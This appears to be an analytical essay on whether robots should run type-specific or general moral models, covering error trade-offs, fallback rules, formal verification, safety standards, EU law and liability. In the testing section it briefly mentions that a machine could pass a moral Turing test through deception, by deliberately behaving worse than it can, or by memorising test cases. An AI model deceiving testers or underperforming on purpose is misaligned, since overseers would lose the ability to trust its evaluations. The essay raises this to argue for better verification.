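Figure's *Helix* describes a robot that adapts quickly to a partner robot's changing movements during shared work. Robots that look after people together also need a way to settle which of them should help and whose rule takes priority. This requires a few common rules about emergencies, handovers and priority, but not identical moral codes. Separate codes therefore work well together only if their makers agree on something like a shared core. The maker of a general model would need the same agreement with the makers of any robots that ran a different model.

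### How often must a robot leave its job for a general model to pay?

A worked example shows how the choice depends on a robot's surroundings. All the figures in it are invented. A general model first has to identify its role, and gets this right 98 per cent of the time. It then makes a wrong decision in 1 per cent of cases when it is right about its role and in 30 per cent when it is wrong. Its overall error rate is

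0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%

A single-job model doesn't have to identify its role. It errs in 1 per cent of decisions within its job and 40 per cent of those outside it. If 5 per cent of cases are outside its job, its error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

If only 1 per cent of cases are outside the job, the single-job model's error rate falls to 1.39 per cent, which is lower than the general model's. Each percentage point of outside cases adds 0.39 points to that rate, so the general model makes fewer errors once more than about 1.5 per cent of cases are outside the job.

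The break-even point moves a long way when one of the invented figures changes.

| Change | New break-even share of outside cases |
|---|---|
| The general model mistakes its role 5% of the time instead of 2% | 3.7% |
| The general model errs in 2% of decisions, instead of 1%, when right about its role | 4.0% |
| The single-job model errs in 10% of outside cases instead of 40% | 6.4% |

The second row matters because specialisation might make a robot better at its ordinary work, and one extra percentage point of skill at that work more than doubles the break-even share. The third row represents a single-job robot that usually notices when it can't handle a situation and gets help.

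The 98 per cent in the example would also probably vary, because a general model would mistake its role more often in strange situations. A figure from a quiet care home could be far too optimistic for a railway station. A manager could reduce these mistakes by telling the robot what its job is, though the robot would still have to recognise when something more urgent had come up.

This arithmetic counts all errors equally, so two unnecessary knocks on a bedroom door count as worse than one unattended stroke. A designer should weight each error by the harm it does. If the single-job model's most harmful errors are outside its job, as they would be for a delivery robot that drove past injured people, the general model becomes worthwhile even when a smaller share of cases falls outside that job.

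A robot behind barriers, like the one at BMW, should meet very few cases outside its job, so a single-job model suits it. A humanoid in a family home will meet visitors, pets, arguments and accidents, and probably more than 1.5 per cent of its morally important decisions will involve them. Makers could check this by recording how often their robots meet situations that the code for their job does not cover.

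### What to do when the robot doesn't recognise the situation

Both kinds of model need a fallback rule for when the robot cannot tell which norms apply. The robot could stop, ask someone nearby or call a person who can take over.

Stopping is the simplest rule, and it is often right. A robot that is unsure whether the object on the floor is a toy or a hamster can wait without doing harm. But stopping is harmful when someone depends on the robot's next movement. A care robot that freezes while lifting a resident out of the bath leaves her suspended, and a car that stops on a level crossing endangers everyone in it. Cutting the power can be even worse if the robot stands on two legs. NEO weighs 66 pounds (30 kilograms), according to 1X, and could fall on someone beside it. Safety standards for humanoids also have to address this risk.

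A better rule is for the robot to reach a state in which nobody depends on it, and then stop. The care robot would lower the resident onto a seat first, and a kitchen robot would put down the hot pan. Designers have to define these safe states for each task and body, so part of the fallback will be specific to each kind of robot even if the moral model is general.

Asking works only if the person nearby can answer and has the authority to decide. A nurse authorized by the doctor can decide whether a patient can have a painkiller early, but a visiting grandchild can't. The woman in the corridor may be unable to answer, so the robot should treat her silence as a reason to get help.

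A robot can call a person only if someone is available, and owners have to book NEO's remote experts in advance, which is no use in an emergency. Owners must also give active consent each time an expert connects, according to AINews. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but an unconscious owner cannot consent. Owners could decide when they buy the robot whether it may connect someone without their consent if they collapse.

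Calls also take up people's time. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions a day and calls its owner about the 5 per cent that are outside its job. The owner will get 50 calls a day and soon start ignoring them. The robot should handle minor uncertainties itself by choosing actions it can easily undo, and call only when a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

None of these rules helps when a robot is confident but wrong about its job. If a general model mistakes a care shift for a delivery round and registers no uncertainty, its fallback won't trigger. Designers should therefore give the shared core a few triggers that apply in every role, such as smoke, a cry for help or an unresponsive person on the floor. A robot that was wrong about its job could then still call for help when it found the woman in the corridor.

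## Which option is easier to test, certify and correct?

A robot that is confident but wrong gives its owner no warning, so somebody has to look for such faults before the robot goes on sale and correct the ones that turn up later. How much work this takes depends partly on whether the robot's moral model is type-specific or general, and at least as much on whether the model consists of written rules or learned behaviour.

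### Checking answers or checking reasoning

An inspector can give a robot test cases and judge its answers, or examine how the robot reaches them. Arnold and Scheutz preferred the second approach, because a machine could pass the moral Turing test through deception or bad reasoning. It could also pass while behaving worse than it can, because it only has to resemble a person. They admitted that verifying a robot's reasoning was difficult and would get harder as systems grew.

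Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2024), in *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents*, add that a machine could pass a test by memorising enough examples, which would not guarantee that it would behave sensibly in a case it had never seen. The test of GenEth's agreement with ethicists has a similar weakness, since more than half its questions were cases GenEth had been trained on.

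*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends the test as a good sufficient test, meaning that an AI that passes it acts morally. However, a regulator must estimate how thousands of copies of a robot will behave in kitchens and corridors that no examiner has visited.

Testing a robot's outputs can help if the test cases are new, numerous and similar to the ones the robot will meet. If a robot makes no serious mistake in n such cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a serious mistake. A general model that does six jobs needs about 3,000 trials for each job, because a good record in making deliveries is poor evidence that a robot will behave well at a bedside. The total is about 18,000 trials, the same as for six separate models.

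Retraining a model to correct a fault requires more retesting if the model is general. Developers repeat 3,000 trials for a type-specific model but should repeat all 18,000 for a general one, because narrow training can change a large model's behaviour in unrelated situations.

### Proving what an aircraft will choose

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a description of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. In model checking, the most popular method, a program searches every possible run of the system for one that breaks the requirement.

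Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied this to an uncrewed aircraft. They gave it an ethical policy, which has two parts:

Pol = ⟨E, ≥⟩

E is a finite set of ethical principles, and ≥ orders them by how bad it is to violate each one, with ties allowed. The aircraft ranks plans higher when they violate fewer and less serious principles.

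Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a test in which the aircraft has to make an emergency landing. The aircraft's policy has four principles, from most to least serious: not harming people, not harming animals, not damaging the aircraft and not damaging property.

| Landing place | Principle violated | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | First |
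| Empty public road | Do not damage property | Joint second |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property | Joint second |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people | Last |

The model checker tried every combination of available landing places. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would use the road only if no empty field was available. Four places give 15 combinations in which at least one is available, few enough to check by hand, but 20 places would give more than a million. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) warns that the number of states can grow too large for a model checker to search fully.

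A narrow job keeps that number down, and its rules may already be written. Webster and colleagues checked a program for flying a pilotless aircraft against the Rules of the Air, much as an examiner would check a human pilot. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) reports that they still had to translate the rules into temporal logic, which expresses what must hold at different times. A team building a care robot could start from a hospital manual, but no manual settles when the robot should tell a daughter about her mother's fall.

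Nallur noted in 2020 that model checkers could not handle changing circumstances in real time. This is a problem for robots that learn new norms while in use. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a robot could store what it learns as explicit rules, recheck them against standard scenarios and alert someone if a user's preferences conflict with ordinary ethics.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

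A proof can show that a machine follows its rules even when the rules are wrong. Dennis and Fisher discovered this with a smart-home program that reasoned by the principle of double effect. This principle, which comes from Catholic theology, allows an action with both good and bad results only if the good outweighs the bad, the agent does not intend the bad, and the bad is not a means to the good. The developers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because it uses electricity, and +10 to people's safety.

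In the scenario, a fire starts in the dark. The home ought to turn on the lights and get everyone out, which has a total value of +9. But the lights have a small negative value, and they are a means to safety because people need them to find their way out. The principle therefore rules out turning them on, and the home does not evacuate anyone. A test in daylight would miss this fault because people could already see.

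Dennis and Fisher think many people would have overlooked this problem even if they had read the rules in plain English. They therefore reject the view that a moral code is correct once the people it affects have approved it. Engineers also need to test the code in scenarios where the right answer is clear. For example, they can check that the home always evacuates people in a fire, by day or night. The developers could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on, so that the cost is no longer a means to an end.

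The mistake came from applying a general principle, so it could recur in other machines. If a company used the same principle in its care robots and counted waking a resident as a small harm, a robot would not be allowed to wake her to get her out of a burning building.

### Can engineers verify a general model?

Nobody could prove how a general model would behave in every robot and every building, but engineers can sometimes verify the moral part on its own. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield did this for a consequence engine like those in Winfield's robots.

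They first checked the engine as part of a robot in a simulated world. Two "humans" moved at random intervals towards a hole, and the robot was supposed to stop them from falling in while it travelled to a goal. Model checking needs a finite number of states, so they replaced the physical arena with a grid of 25 squares. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that nobody fell. One human never fell, but the other fell with a probability of about 72 per cent, because the robot's first move took it to a far corner. In the earlier experiment with physical robots, the robot had saved at least one human in about 58 per cent of runs. Each figure depends on the particular robot and arena used.

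They then removed the grid and gave the engine four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes, in which a human or the robot fell into the hole or collided with something. The model checker searched all 65,536 possible sets of predictions and proved that the engine would select an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do the same. The proof doesn't depend on the robot's body or surroundings, so it holds for any robot that uses the same engine, provided the robot predicts outcomes correctly.

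This is good evidence that engineers could verify a shared core once for many kinds of robot, but the core that Dennis and colleagues verified was very simple. They acknowledged that it could not distinguish between contexts and would be inadequate for a home where privacy conflicts with a duty to report. Adding contexts would make the core more useful but give the model checker more to search.

To limit this problem, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) proposes separate "evidential reasoners" that each assess one matter, such as safety or privacy, and an "ethical arbiter" that compares their results and decides. Engineers could then verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of its information. A care robot and a delivery robot might share an arbiter but need different software to recognise a threat to someone's privacy.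 The paper is a proposal, so it does not show how well the parts would work together.

Learned models are much harder to verify. Verification usually assumes that a system's behaviour will stay the same, but a learning system's behaviour changes, as Winfield and Jirotka (2018) point out in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics*. They add that inspecting the inside of a neural network to find out why it made a particular decision is more or less impossible. Both problems affect a network trained only on care work as well as one trained on everything. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) concludes that complete formal verification is probably unrealistic for complex systems, though it can provide some evidence. Researchers are still developing these methods. *Formal Raising* (2026), for instance, proposes checking ethical properties throughout an AI system's development.

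### Counting the rules

Sharing rules between written codes can save work. Suppose a hypothetical company makes six kinds of robot, and each kind needs 20 common rules and five of its own.

With separate codes, the company maintains 6 × 25 = 150 rules. With a shared core and modules, it maintains 20 + (6 × 5) = 50, but it also has to check the core with each of the six modules.

Rules can conflict, so the company should also check them in pairs. A code of 25 rules has 300 pairs, so six separate codes have 1,800. With a shared core, the company checks the core's 190 pairs once. Each module then adds 110 pairs, 100 between its rules and the core's and ten among its own. With six modules, the total is 190 + (6 × 110) = 850.

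| Design | Rules to maintain | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate codes | 150 | 1,800 |
| Shared core, each robot with only its own module | 50 | 850 |
| One general model containing all the rules | 50 | 1,225 |

The general model has more pairs of rules to test than the modular design because any two of its 50 rules might become active together. For example, if it mistakes a night patrol for a care shift, its rules about filming and bedside privacy could both apply. A robot with only its own module can't make that mistake.

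A shared code would save less work if its rules had to be worded differently for each kind of robot. "Keep a safe distance" means something different for a vacuum cleaner than for a car, so engineers who agree on that wording may still need separate tests.

A shared code also makes faults easier to correct. The company changes a shared rule once instead of six times, though it should still recheck all six combinations. With separate codes, a team may forget to make the change. If each of the six teams independently has a 5 per cent chance of forgetting, the chance that at least one does is about 26 per cent.

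However, a fault in the core reaches every robot. If the company has sold 1,000 robots of each kind, a bad core rule affects 6,000 machines, compared with 1,000 for a bad rule in one separate code. Having more robots may reveal the fault sooner, but they may also all fail on the same day. The company can reduce this danger by installing each change in a few robots of every kind before updating the rest.

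### Safety standards for machines

Machine safety standards already have something like a shared core with modules. The type A standard, ISO 12100, sets out general principles for assessing and reducing the risks of any machine. Type B standards cover matters that many machines share, such as emergency stops and safe distances from moving parts. Type C standards each cover a particular kind of machine, and include ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots.

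If a type C standard differs from a type A or B standard, the type C standard takes precedence for the machines it covers. This works because all three types are meant to prevent injuries, and the specialists who write a type C standard know that machine's hazards best. The same rule would be dangerous in a moral code, because a security company could write a module that allowed its robots to humiliate trespassers, and the module would override a core rule against humiliating people.

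The standards also contain little about moral conduct. Winfield and Jirotka contrast ISO 13482, which covers the safety of one class of robot, with the British standard BS 8611, which covers ethical hazards in every class. Those hazards include deception, addiction and loss of privacy. BS 8611 dates from 2016, and *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 edition. The standard gives designers guidance on finding and reducing these hazards, but it is not a moral code that a robot could run.

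| Standard | Robots covered | Stage | A moral question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Published in 2014; ISO later began a revision to cover service robots more widely | Should the robot report a refused pill? |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | New edition in 2025 | Should the robot stop work to get help for a visitor who collapses nearby? |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that have to balance, including many humanoids | ISO began work in 2025 | What does the robot owe people when it changes jobs? |
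| BS 8611 | All robots | Published in 2016, new edition in 2023 | Which duty comes first when two conflict? |

A care robot could meet its safety standard and still repeat a resident's secrets to her neighbours. The manufacturer would have to rely on privacy law, the care home's policies or its own moral judgment to decide what the robot may repeat.

### Self-driving cars have some moral rules

Cars are an exception. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life ahead of animals and property, and forbid using personal features such as age or sex to choose between possible victims of an unavoidable crash. They also forbid offsetting one victim against another, although the commission thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It also thought that real dilemmas depend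 too much on the situation for anyone to standardise the answer.

The commission's rules were not law, but Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made the ban on weighing lives by personal features binding. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban and also forbid a car from putting its passengers' lives above those of people outside it. A manufacturer therefore can't program its cars to favor saving the young, a preference Awad found in the Moral Machine survey.

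These laws are evidence that legislators can agree on moral rules for one kind of robot, in this case a machine that was already subject to licensing and could obviously kill people. But the reason for ignoring a victim's age isn't specific to cars. It applies equally to a robot choosing whom to pull from a collapsed building, which the car rules don't cover.

The approval process also favours separate codes. Under type approval, an authority approves a vehicle design, and that approval covers every car the manufacturer builds to it. UN rules require manufacturers to determine whether a software update affects anything the authority has approved. If a car and a vacuum cleaner shared a moral core, a correction made for the vacuum cleaner could mean that the car needs approval again. The manufacturer might then delay the correction, or keep the old core in the car and lose much of the benefit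 of sharing one.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU is changing its rules for AI in robots. Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026) explains that the new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period. The regulation mainly concerns health and physical safety, but it also requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress of working with a machine. That could cover a robot that frightens people by approaching too fast, but it wouldn't cover whether a robot should leave its work to help a stranger.

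The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Under the original Act, some robot makers would have had to comply with both it and the Machinery Regulation. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published in July 2026, changed this. KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write them. The Act's rules for listed high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in other products from 2 August 2028.

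In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the change because the Commission has until August 2028 to add the AI safeguards. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. This is a reasonable concern about physical safety, but even if the Commission added the safeguards immediately, the moral gap would remain unless it also regulated more than health and safety.

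A company that puts a general model into a robot has to deal with two sets of rules, one for the model's developer and one for the machine's manufacturer, and neither specifies what the delivery robot owes the woman in the corridor.

### Who answers when a robot fails?

With a type-specific model, one company may write the moral code, build the robot and answer for both. Nurses or pilots, who know the job well, can help write the code. A general model usually involves more companies. A developer supplies the model, a manufacturer adapts it to a robot's body, and a care home adds its own instructions. If the robot then drives past an injured person, each of the three can blame the others.

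Alaieri and Vellino, in *A Decision-Making Model for Ethical (Ro)bots*, divide a robot's decision into ten stages so that people can work out who is responsible for what. The robot sets a goal, collects and analyses information, checks whether it can reuse an earlier decision, and generates alternatives. It then rules out forbidden options, predicts and evaluates the consequences of the rest, makes a decision and acts on it.

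Investigators could use these stages to find out why the delivery robot left the woman on the floor. If it mistook her for a rug, the fault was in its sensors or image recognition. If calling for help was never one of its options, the manufacturer probably left that out. If it considered calling but gave more weight to delivering on time, the fault was in the moral code. It might also have reused its decision from the day before, when she was only stretching her back.

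Investigators need a record to tell these faults apart. Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI fails to notice a worker, so the emergency brake never engages. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure, and the driver may have to explain an accident caused by someone else's design. Winfield and Jirotka want robots to carry an "ethical black box" that records sensor data and the robot's internal state, like the flight recorder in an aircraft. They expected each field to have its own standard for these recorders.

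Separate recorder standards would make it harder to learn from accidents in other fields. Suppose a care robot leaves an unconscious man alone because it misclassifies him as asleep. Makers of delivery and security robots should find out whether their machines would make the same mistake. A shared core would let them look up the rule that failed and see which robots use it, whereas under separate codes someone would have to notice that two differently worded rules have the same fault. A few common entries in every recorder would help, such as how the robot classified the situation, which rule it applied and which options it rejected.

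The law also affects who pays when a robot causes harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make the supplier of a faulty component liable alongside the manufacturer. The developer of a general model could therefore have to pay for injuries caused by another company's robot. The directive covers injuries, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not compensate someone merely because a robot disclosed a secret, so the victim would have to claim under another law.

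### What can a small maker afford?

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that complying with the AI Act costs between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. At those prices, compliance for six separate systems would cost between €143,100 and €242,400. Many robot makers won't face these costs because of the machinery exemption, but the figures give some idea of what another layer of checks might cost them.

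A company that makes six kinds of robot could save money with a shared core if regulators accepted one assessment of that core for all six. If regulators assessed every complete robot from scratch, the company would still save on writing rules but very little on certification.

A company that makes only robot lawnmowers may need very few moral rules, and it can write and test them without buying a large AI model. Adapting a general model would give the company more behaviour to check, and the supplier might change the model without asking. The Digital Omnibus simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, but this does not make the robot easier to test.

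A small company that makes household humanoids has less choice, because it could never foresee and write rules for everything that happens in a home. It will probably have to buy a general model and rely on the model developer's tests for much of the robots' moral behaviour. A public core of common rules, with published tests, would reduce that dependence. In the invented example, a company with one kind of robot would then write five rules instead of 25.

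### The best case for each option

Separate codes are most attractive for a dangerous job with few options and established rules, such as landing an aircraft in an emergency. Engineers can check every combination the code allows for, specialists can judge whether the rules are right, and one authority can approve the result. The authority doesn't have to reopen that approval when a different kind of robot, such as a care robot, behaves badly.

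The case for a general model is strongest where people can't list the situations in advance. *Moral competency in autonomous agents* points out that designers cannot anticipate every way a robot might do harm. A proof about 25 rules doesn't help in a situation that none of them covers. A general model may handle that situation sensibly, but an inspector who insisted on complete proof would bar it from homes and approve a narrower robot that ignored a choking child. The general model's developers would have to rely on large numbers of tests and keep testing after every update.

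A shared core with modules works best when the core is short, explicit and slow to change. Engineers could verify the core's priorities once and check each module against it, and specialists could write the rules for their own fields. The company would also have to decide in advance which core rules no module may override, and give one person the authority to withdraw a faulty core from every robot at once.
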